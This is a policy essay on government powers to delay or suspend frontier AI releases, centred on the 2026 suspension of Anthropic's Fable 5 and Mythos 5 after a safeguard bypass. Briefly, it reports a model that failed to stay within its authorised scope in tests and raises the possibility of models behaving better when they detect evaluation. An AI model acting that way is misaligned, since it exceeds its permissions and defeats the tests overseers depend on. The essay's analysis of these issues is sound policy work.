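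On 1 September, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability and said only a small group of testers would get its full cyber tools, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI later shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

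The developer decides what justifies such a delay and can end it at any time. SB 53 gives the delay a little legal force if the developer promised it in its own framework.

Outsiders can't always tell who chose to delay a model. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the administration had opposed wider civilian access to Mythos while the NSA kept using it.

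### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 a week before Fable 5 came out. It directed agencies to design a voluntary process for developers to give the government early access to their models. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the NSA decides which models are "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. A draft had proposed up to 90 days, but industry representatives argued that this would slow releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

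The 30 days end when the partners get the model, and the order doesn't set how long they have it before the public does. If they had it for another month, the public would get it about 60 days after the government did. The order also gives no official the power to stop a launch if the tests go badly, and its section on frontier models disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the scheme could miss dangers if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria cover too few models, or if the review is too short. Federal systems holding sensitive details of models could also attract attackers. Agencies had until 1 August to design the framework, so Anthropic had no finished procedure to follow when it launched Fable 5. It gave the government a preview anyway, according to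 HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Project Glasswing partners could use it, to defend computer systems.

The government had seen the model before the launch. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations helped test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. A Financial Times report published in The Irish Times, *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, cites people close to the matter who said that agencies within the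 Commerce Department, which later issued the order, had tested the model and approved it for launch. No law required their approval, so "approved" may mean only that the testers raised no objection.

Amazon, which has invested $13 billion in Anthropic, set off the dispute. Its researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon then reported the finding to the government on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and at least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning.

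Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to Axios' source at the company, the government called and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. Anthropic did not comply. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, wherever that person was, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models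 down for everyone. Its older models stayed available. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the new models, also lost access to them.

Officials disagreed about what would end the suspension. One told the Financial Times that fixing the bypass could be enough. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, another told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. Anthropic could work on fixing the bypass but could do very little about the government's defences.

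On 26 June, after daily talks, Lutnick let selected American organisations and their foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. He wrote that Anthropic had "committed to work with the U.S. government on protocols and standards and releases" but did not elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days before it went offline, and the public got it back on 1 July, more than 18 days later.

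By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported bypass in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick said his department had worked to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. An official would describe a licensing system that way, but the executive order had said it did not create one.

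### How dangerous was the bypass?

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the government had warned Anthropic about the bypass and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix it or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. Sacks said the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable, and called the export order a reluctant last resort. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

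Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor, already known software flaws. Anthropic says its later tests showed that several less capable models could identify the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to demonstrate how to exploit one flaw, and Anthropic says every model it tried could do the same, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it.

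Both sides could be right about the facts, because they were judging different things. Anthropic compared what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to produce with what other models can produce. The government could worry about what the next bypass might unlock, since Anthropic says the underlying model, with fewer safeguards, finds and exploits flaws better than any other. Anthropic's best answer is that no tester had found a method that broke the safeguards broadly. That makes a serious bypass less likely, but the company expects someone to find one eventually.

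The government's explanation fits Fable 5 better than Mythos 5, because a way around Fable's safeguards did not change who could use Mythos. Anthropic had already limited Mythos to vetted partners.

The order did not cover OpenAI's models, although Anthropic said GPT-5.5 could do what Amazon's researchers had made Fable 5 do. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the Financial Times that the government should expect OpenAI's and Google's models to be able to do similar things. An administration official told Axios that no other model exceeded the bar set by Mythos, and that any future model at that level would have to go through the administration. This gives a reason for treating Anthropic differently. But the official did not say how anyone would measure the bar, so a rival could not know whether its next model was above it.

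Some critics suspected that the June suspension was revenge for an earlier dispute. In February, after Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used in fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, Trump had ordered agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon had moved to label it a supply-chain risk. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth linked the suspension to the dispute in a triumphant post on X, but the administration said they were unrelated.

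Harris and Cho report that the courts have since divided over the supply-chain labels. In August a judge in California struck down one label, partly because it violated Anthropic's free-speech and due-process rights. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld another, which the Pentagon had imposed under a different statute. The California ruling makes suspicion about the June order more reasonable, but neither court was deciding why Commerce issued it.

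### Whether export law covers a hosted model

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department has regularly sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. A letter takes effect without public consultation, which makes it one of the government's fastest tools.

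Lutnick cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation lets the Commerce Department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

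These powers fit a model's weights best, because a copy of the weights is a copy of the technology. Under the deemed-export rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) notes that Anthropic's weights never leave its servers. A control limited to the weights would therefore affect some foreign employees but not ordinary customers, and it might shut out the researchers who could fix the problem.

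A customer who asks Fable 5 a question receives only an answer. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce stated that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that in 2016 the department said "theoretical or potential access" to technology does not count as releasing it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown infers that legislators thought Commerce lacked that power. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes put into law a power that an agency already claims.

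Commerce has since restricted remote access to advanced chips. In November it required overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia and some other countries to identify their end users, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). That rule is about renting chips, so it doesn't settle whether sending a question to a model is an export.

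The government could argue that every answer from a model counts as a transfer of the model, because a foreign laboratory can send it huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review responds that the deemed-export rule doesn't cover ordinary finished software, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The possibility of laborious copying is therefore a weak basis for the government's argument.

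Rozenshtein offers the government a better theory, which is that an answer explaining how to build or use a controlled hacking tool might itself be controlled technology. But Lutnick's letter restricted whole models, not particular answers, and did not identify the controlled items that those answers would help someone make. This theory would justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers.

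The order's breadth is another weakness. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, yet the order also blocked Canadian programmers working for Legion LegalTech, a small legal-software company in California. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

Export rules also exempt software that a company has distributed widely, and Anthropic had offered Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. Commerce could reply that Anthropic kept the software on its own servers and distributed only access to it. But if giving people access doesn't distribute the software, it is hard to see how it could export the software.

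The order therefore looks strongest against foreign employees who handle the weights and weakest against foreign customers, who were its main target. Legion sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the controls a week later, which left little for a judge to block. Courts may not test the theory until Commerce uses it again.

### What "voluntary" means when an order is possible

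On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. According to Mayer Brown, OpenAI had shown the government what the model could do and staggered the launch at the government's request. OpenAI called this a "short-term step", and the public release followed in July. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes the partners as "government-approved", whereas OpenAI said it had shared their participation with the government. These accounts leave unclear whether officials could veto customers or OpenAI alone chose them.

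No statute required OpenAI to agree, and the framework the executive order called for was not due for another five weeks. But OpenAI had just seen its main rival lose its best model for refusing a similar request. In a hypothetical example, a 14-day delay costs a developer $16.7 million a day, or $234 million in total. If refusing carries a 50% chance of a suspension that would cost $600 million, the developer expects to lose $300 million by refusing. It therefore agrees, and the government gets the delay without having to show that it has the power to order one.

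That calculation doesn't prove that OpenAI agreed out of fear. The company may have wanted help from security experts before a wide release, and it said publicly that a staggered launch was the best way to reach more users within weeks. A delay is fully voluntary if the developer could refuse and lose only the benefits of cooperating, but after 12 June no American developer with a comparable model could be sure that refusing would have no other consequences.

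In October Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official who sits on Trump's "super intelligence" task force, made the threat explicit, vowing to use tools including export controls if AI companies don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026), which covers the interview, quotes him as saying, "You can’t give models the control over humans." Almost nobody in the industry would disagree with that, but developers can't tell from it what they must do to avoid an order.

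Some threat may be necessary, because a purely voluntary review would work with cautious developers but a reckless one could decline it. CEPA, a foreign-policy research institute, criticises the Fable order as blunt but accepts that voluntary frameworks may in practice need coercive tools behind them. But the June order gave developers little idea of when officials would carry out the threat. It also showed that a company could let the government test its model, hear no objection, and still lose it three days after launch.

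### European powers to restrict or withdraw a model

The European Commission has a clearer power under Article 93 of the AI Act, which lets it request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. This power took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can first demand documents and evaluate the model itself, and it can hold a structured dialogue in which the provider offers to reduce the risk. If the Commission accepts the offer, it can make those commitments binding.

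The Act calls these measures requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one, so a European request is closer to an order than the request OpenAI received in June. Before the Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk, its evaluation must raise a serious and substantiated concern. The clause on withdrawal doesn't repeat that condition. A provider would argue that the Commission needs at least as much evidence for a harsher measure, and the EU's general principle of proportionality supports this.

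Article 93 is most useful after release, because a provider could contest an attempt to block a first launch by citing the Act's exclusion for research and testing. Even after release, a recall would have little effect on a model with open weights.

Italy showed in 2023 that a regulator can shut off a chatbot without an AI law. The GDPR allows a data protection authority to ban a company from processing personal data. On 30 March 2023 Italy's authority, the Garante, used this power to stop OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. OpenAI could hardly run ChatGPT there without processing that data, so it blocked Italian users. On 11 April the Garante published a list of changes that would let the service return. OpenAI made enough of them to restore it on 28 April.

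The Garante and the Commerce Department each restricted a product through a law about something else, but the Italian order did much less unintended harm. OpenAI could tell roughly where its users were, so it cut off only Italy. Anthropic had to shut its product down for everyone to comply with an order about foreigners, because it could not see its users' citizenship. The Garante also published its conditions within two weeks, so OpenAI knew what it had to do to get the order lifted.

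The Italian order was about privacy, and a data protection regulator would struggle to use the same power against a model if the only concern was its hacking ability.

### Emergency powers before Congress

If the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers had been law in June, Lutnick could have openly ordered a suspension instead of writing a rule about foreigners that he must have known would affect everyone. The dispute would have been about whether the danger was serious and imminent enough, which is a better question for a court than whether a chatbot's answer counts as an export.

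The AI Kill Switch Act would allow emergency orders and require developers to be able to shut their systems down. Anthropic removed two models within about five hours of receiving Lutnick's letter, so the shutdown requirement might change little for models that a developer runs on its own servers. It would matter more for systems that run inside other companies' products.

Senator Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act would make something like the executive order's early access compulsory. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act comes closest to a licence, because it would make deployment depend on federal evaluation. The Remote Access Security Act would strengthen the case for restricting foreign customers, but would give Commerce no power over a model's American users.

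| Source of the power | Who decides | When it applies | What it allows | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Developer, at the government's request | Before trusted partners get the model | Up to 30 days of government access | In force, voluntary |
| Export-control letter | Commerce Department | Before or after release | A licence requirement for foreign users | Used in June 2026, legally doubtful |
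| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Mainly after release | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | In force since August 2026 |
| GDPR | National data protection authority | While a company processes personal data | A ban on the processing | Used against ChatGPT in 2023 |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department | Internal use or after release | Emergency orders | Proposed |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Mainly after release | Emergency orders | Proposed |
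| Secure A.I. Development Act | NSA | At least 21 days before release | Compulsory government access | Proposed |

### Due process, free speech and the security reply

The American constitution normally requires the government to give a company notice, reasons and a hearing before it takes away something valuable. Anthropic got a telephone call and then a letter that gave no specific account of the danger. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that Commerce had published no criteria, and calls the directive the preclearance regime that the executive order had disclaimed. This goes too far as a legal argument, because the disclaimer covers only what that section of the order authorises and doesn't change export law. The complaint about fair warning is stronger, because a developer that read the executive order in the first week of June would have concluded that it didn't need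 permission to launch.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, worries that developers will always have to wonder which law an official may use next. Developers can't plan for a shutdown whose grounds they learn only afterwards, as they can for a 30-day review they know about. Customers face some of that uncertainty too. Legion told the court that the suspension threatened its existence, although nobody had accused it of anything.

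Officials can answer that a hearing takes time, during which an attacker who had the bypass could use it. Publishing the reasons might also have told more people how to use the bypass. The Supreme Court has long accepted that the government may sometimes act before holding a hearing. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), it let a city seize and destroy food that inspectors considered rotten, because the owner could sue afterwards.

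That precedent depends on a proper hearing later, and export law provides a poor one. The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from the statute that companies ordinarily use to challenge agencies in court. A company can still claim that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but it may struggle to get a judge to consider whether the evidence justified the order. Urgency also explains the Friday deadline much better than it explains the government's failure to publish even a general standard in the 18 days that followed.

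The free-speech objection rests on people's right to receive information, since a language model produces text and code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export rules on encryption software, an American appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. Legion made the related argument that the model and its answers are "informational materials" which the government may not restrict. Harvard Law Review points out that this exemption comes from sanctions law and that the export statute has no equivalent, so Legion would have to rely mainly on the Constitution.

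The government can reply that it restricted what the model could do to computers, regardless of the opinions it expressed, and courts allow more regulation of that kind. The court in *Junger* also accepted that national security can outweigh the protection of code. The free speech objection would be much stronger if Anthropic could show that officials wanted to punish its public views on weapons and surveillance. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may try to persuade a business but may not threaten it with legal action to suppress speech they dislike. A developer that agreed to a "voluntary" delay could rely on that case only if the officials' real aim was to suppress speech, which would be hard to prove if the model posed a plausible danger.

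The two sides disagree more about the limits of this power than about whether the government should have it. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts, and Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards and a procedure. A statute could let an emergency order take effect at once, but require confidential written reasons within a day, a stated condition for lifting the order, and a judge's review within two weeks. It could also require the same test for every developer's models. Under such a statute, Commerce could still have shut down Fable 5 on that Friday night, but it would have had to explain to a judge before the end of June why GPT-5.5 was still online.

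## Deciding whether a delay will work and how long it should last

A government with the legal power to delay a model's release still has to decide whether a delay would make anyone safer, which usually depends on what people do during that time. A model that is dangerous on 1 March will be just as dangerous on 31 March unless somebody has strengthened its safeguards or repaired the systems it could attack.

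### Seven conditions for a useful delay

| Condition | Reason | Sign that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The danger comes from outside access | The developer can still use the model during a release delay | The worst incidents happen in testing or internal research |
| The weights are not public | Nobody can recall a published copy | Anyone can download the model |
| No equivalent model is available | Attackers will use the substitute | Evaluators get the same dangerous results from a model already on sale |
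| A stated test can end the delay | The developer needs to know what to fix | Officials disagree about what would end the delay |
| The evaluator has the staff and access to finish | A half-finished test is a poor basis for a decision | Models wait in a queue, or the evaluator can't examine the version without safeguards |
| Someone uses the time | Waiting alone only postpones the harm | Known flaws stay unrepaired |
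| The developer can bear the cost | A bankrupt developer can't guard its weights or fix its model | The company would run out of cash before the delay ends |

A release delay would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack happened during a test. Stolen weights are a less clear case than published ones, because if only one foreign intelligence service has a copy, a delay still keeps the model from ordinary criminals.

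Whether an equivalent model exists depends on which ability is dangerous. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, says it is "just not true" that Anthropic's Mythos finds software flaws better than other models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) cites Britain's AI Security Institute, which reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multistep attacks. Both claims could be true, since finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. An evaluator should therefore compare models on the ability that worries the government. Delaying Mythos may achieve little if that ability is finding flaws, but the case for a delay is much stronger if it is carrying out whole attacks.

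Developers also can't work towards a test they haven't seen. The White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not made it public when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. Officials have one good reason for secrecy, which is that a developer could train a model to pass a published test without making it safer. But officials could publish the standard and keep the individual questions secret, as examiners do.

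The last condition matters most for start-ups. A leading developer can keep selling its older models during a delay, but a start-up with one unreleased model, $60 million in cash and costs of $40 million a month would be bankrupt in six weeks.

### A worked example

Suppose a 30-day delay costs $500 million and lowers by one percentage point the chance that someone uses the model to cause $100 billion of harm. The delay reduces expected harm by $1 billion (1% of $100 billion), which is twice what it costs. But if rivals already sell equivalent models, many attackers will use those instead. If only a fifth of the benefit is left, the delay saves $200 million, which is $300 million less than it costs.

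A delay is worthwhile if sqH > C, where H is the harm, q is the reduction in its probability, s is the share of the benefit that remains after attackers switch to other models, and C is the cost of the delay. Nobody can measure q accurately for a new model, so it is more useful to ask how large q would have to be. In the example, it must be at least half a percentage point if there are no substitutes, and 2.5 points if substitutes leave only a fifth of the benefit. Officials should order a delay only if they can explain how it would reduce the risk by at least that much.

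All of this assumes the delay prevents some harm. If nobody uses the time to reduce the risk, the same expected loss of $1 billion occurs a month later. At a 10% annual discount rate, postponing it is worth only about $8 million.

A delay can pass the test and still be too long. The next table divides the 30 days into three parts, again with invented numbers.

| Days | What happens | Reduction in the chance of harm | Expected saving | Cost |
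|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Testers find the main weaknesses and the developer fixes the easy ones | 0.6 points | $600 million | $167 million |
| 11–20 | The developer fixes the harder ones | 0.3 points | $300 million | $167 million |
| 21–30 | Testers repeat their checks | 0.1 points | $100 million | $167 million |

The last ten days cost more than they save, so the government should end the delay after day 20. The net benefit would then be $567 million, compared with $500 million for the full month. If rival models halved the savings, only the first ten days would be worth their cost.

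The benefit doesn't always grow steadily with each day of delay like this. If the one important repair takes 25 days, a 20-day delay costs $333 million and achieves almost nothing. Before choosing the length of a delay, the government should therefore ask what work remains and how long it will take.

### The developer's loss and society's loss

The $500 million in the example is the developer's lost revenue, and society may lose much less. Suppose customers would have got $800 million of value from the new model. During the delay they use older and rival models instead, which cost about the same to run and give them $650 million of value, so society is $150 million worse off. Most of the developer's lost revenue goes to its competitors or stays with its customers.

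By that measure, even the delay that saves only $200 million would pass. When rivals offer equivalent models, a delay improves safety less, but it also costs society less because customers can use those models instead.

Society can also lose more from a delay than the developer. For example, a hospital that planned to use the model to repair its computer systems might have gained far more than the subscription price, and it may have no good substitute. A delay can also send customers to a less careful rival, which then has more money to train its next model. The government should count these losses when it decides whether to order a delay. The developer's own loss is more useful for predicting how hard it will resist and whether it will survive.

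### Evidence from drug-approval deadlines

A deadline for a review can change how the reviewers work. The best-known evidence comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. Since 1992 it has collected fees from drug companies and in return has had to meet review deadlines. It had six months to review a priority drug and twelve to review a standard one, and the standard deadline was reduced to ten months in 1997. If it missed the deadline for more than one drug in ten, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars that paid for its staff.

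Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, analysed the timing of 1,034 drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month the rate had fallen nearly twelvefold. Approval rates had no such peak before the deadlines existed.

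Carpenter and colleagues then examined what happened to 337 drugs after approval. Compared with other drugs, those that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, which alerts doctors to a serious danger, and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. They suggest that an approaching deadline may cut short the final stage of a review, when officials decide on warnings and plan how to manage a drug's risks.

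The FDA had already found mistakes in an earlier version of this research. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the corrected figures show that 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline (about 13) later had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others (about 11). Carpenter admitted to missing four or five black-box warnings, which is a lot in groups this small, but said many were missing from the FDA's own records too.

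In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalysed the 2012 study's data, correcting what they describe as clear errors and adding factors the study had left out. They found that the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli wasn't a neutral critic, since he had disputed the earlier version of the study as an FDA economist, but the corrections could still be right.

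A difficult drug may also take longer to review and be more likely to cause problems later, even without a deadline. Carpenter and colleagues allowed for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience, but an observational study can't fully rule out this explanation. In 2008, Carpenter said that nobody could point to a single drug and say that two more months would have made the difference, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

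The evidence that deadlines cause a rush of drug approvals is much stronger than the evidence that the rush harmed patients. For AI, this is a reason to record what reviewers left unfinished at the deadline and to let them ask for more time. The evidence is too weak to show that reviews should have no deadline, since patients also suffer when a useful drug arrives late.

### When the evaluator misses its deadline

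If an FDA reviewer misses a deadline, the agency may lose money, but the drug stays off the market. OpenAI proposed the opposite for AI in a blueprint for federal law published in June 2026. The most capable models would have to be evaluated before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. If it didn't finish in time, even because it lacked staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

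Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objects that a rule granting automatic permission, such as OpenAI's, is weakest when the evaluator is most overloaded. She proposes a time-limited extension instead. OpenAI's rule has a reasonable purpose, because an understaffed office could otherwise delay a model for months through no fault of the developer. Khan accepts that avoiding a single government censor is a legitimate aim. But automatic permission also gives a developer a reason to answer the evaluator's questions slowly. The law could at least pause the deadline while the evaluator waits for an answer.

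CAISI is small for this job. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts this year's total at about $15 million, including a government loan, and says that Britain's AI Security Institute has more than three times the staff. CAISI had still completed more than 40 assessments by May, and all five major American developers had agreed to give it early access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. But Transformer notes that the safety reports for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found.

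A House bill would raise CAISI's budget to $20 million. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the office will need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Even with that budget, CAISI may struggle to hire enough experts, since they can earn far more at the companies whose models they would test. In the worked example, a day's delay costs the developer $16.7 million, so shortening a single review by six days would save the developer more than the extra $90 million a year.

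A bigger budget also won't help if officials ignore the results. CAISI's findings seem to have had little influence on the June decision to shut down Anthropic's models, according to Transformer. That month the White House told the office to stop publishing its assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. By November the office had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent leader. Former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Closer ties to the White House might bring CAISI money and attention, but they would make it harder for outsiders to trust a finding that a politically favoured company's model was safe.

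### What defenders did with early access to Mythos

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview is the best available test of whether people use a delay well. Anthropic says its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software by 22 May. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

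Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May, it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

Anthropic expected many more fixes to follow soon. By November, its public list had grown to 37,966 findings of all severities. It had reported 4,866 of these to maintainers, and 217 were marked as fixed (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the analysis behind that article, found that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but recorded only 15 more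 fixes.

Some of the findings weren't worth fixing. VulnCheck counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 that Anthropic had withdrawn. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws and may benefit from casting doubt on a newcomer. But Schneier had also found the low number of repairs strange, and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic says that publishing a flaw before it is repaired would help attackers, and that its count of repairs is probably too low because some maintainers don't announce them. The public list also appears to leave out flaws that partners fixed in their own products.

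The early access therefore seems to have helped organisations that could fix their own code much more than it helped software that depends on volunteers. A longer delay would not have solved that problem, because flaws were being found much faster than they were being fixed. Money for engineers would have helped more. Anthropic says in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to reporting them, fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

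These figures also give a rough idea of how long a delay for security repairs should be. If a defender finds a serious flaw in the first week and confirms it in the second, a repair that takes the average two weeks will be ready on day 28. Users still have to install it, and the software industry usually allows them about 45 days before publishing the details of a flaw, which brings the total to about 73 days. A 30-day delay would be long enough to write many of the repairs, but not to get them onto most people's computers.

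### Fixed windows, tests and staged access

Suppose a developer gives the government a new model, and on day 25 testers find a way around its safeguards. The developer needs three weeks to fix the weakness. With a fixed 30-day delay, the developer can release the model five days later with the weakness still in it. If the model has to pass a test first, the developer can't release it until about day 46. With staged access, vetted hospitals and security teams can use the model from the first day while everyone else waits.

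A fixed window lets the developer plan its launch and prevents officials from dragging out the review. The June executive order sets a fixed window of 30 days, and Senator Warner's bill sets one of 21 days. But a fixed window ends even if no one has learned enough by then.

Making release depend on passing a test matches the length of the delay to the danger, but a badly chosen test could keep a model off the market forever. Castro's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* reports that White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said in the spring that the administration was studying whether models should be "proven safe" before release. Nobody could meet that standard literally, because failing to find a way around a model's safeguards doesn't prove that none exists. A better test would check whether the safeguards hold up against a named team of experts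 for a set number of hours. Even then, a model that recognises when it is being tested might behave better than it would for customers.

Staged access reduces the harm a delay does because the people with the most urgent uses don't have to wait, and it gives defenders a head start. The risk of a leak grows with the number of partners. If each partner has a 0.1% chance a month of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak in a given month is about 5% with 50 partners and 63% with 1,000. A leaked account is much less serious than stolen weights because the developer can cut it off, though only after noticing the leak.

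A sensible law could combine these designs. Vetted defenders would get access from the first day, and the public would wait up to 30 days, or less if the model passed the stated test earlier. The evaluator could extend the delay once, by 14 days, if it published a list of the tests it had not finished. After that, the government would have to justify an emergency order or let the release go ahead. The law would also have to specify which updates need a new review, because if every small update needed one, a developer that improved its model monthly would always have an update under review.

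### Established companies and government leverage

Khan warns that compulsory audits and evaluations could make it harder for start-ups to reach the frontier. Delays would probably hurt them more than fees, since a company that can train a frontier model has already spent hundreds of millions of dollars, while a start-up may have nothing else to sell as it waits. The government could pay for the evaluations and review small companies' models first. It could also exempt models that are clearly weaker than those already on sale, because delaying them would bring almost no benefit. These measures would reduce the advantage of established companies but not remove it, because large developers can also afford staff who deal only with regulators.

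Staged access can favour established companies, because a large software company that gets a powerful model two months early can improve its products before a smaller competitor has seen the model. The developer or the government should therefore choose early-access partners by published criteria and include small organisations that maintain important software. Licences could also restrict partners to using the model for security work.

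Castro argues that any approval system will become political and that the government could use it to punish a company it dislikes. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, cites China as a warning. Algorithm registration there began as a light requirement, but regulators later withheld approval until they were satisfied with a model's politics. Loesel would rather have developers voluntarily share new models with CAISI a few weeks before release.

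This is a strong objection to an open-ended power to delay, especially when the evaluator's staff report to the White House. It is weaker against a short delay with a published test and a judge who can end it. A voluntary system avoids much of the danger, but the developer that most needs a review can decline one.

### Defenders who have to wait

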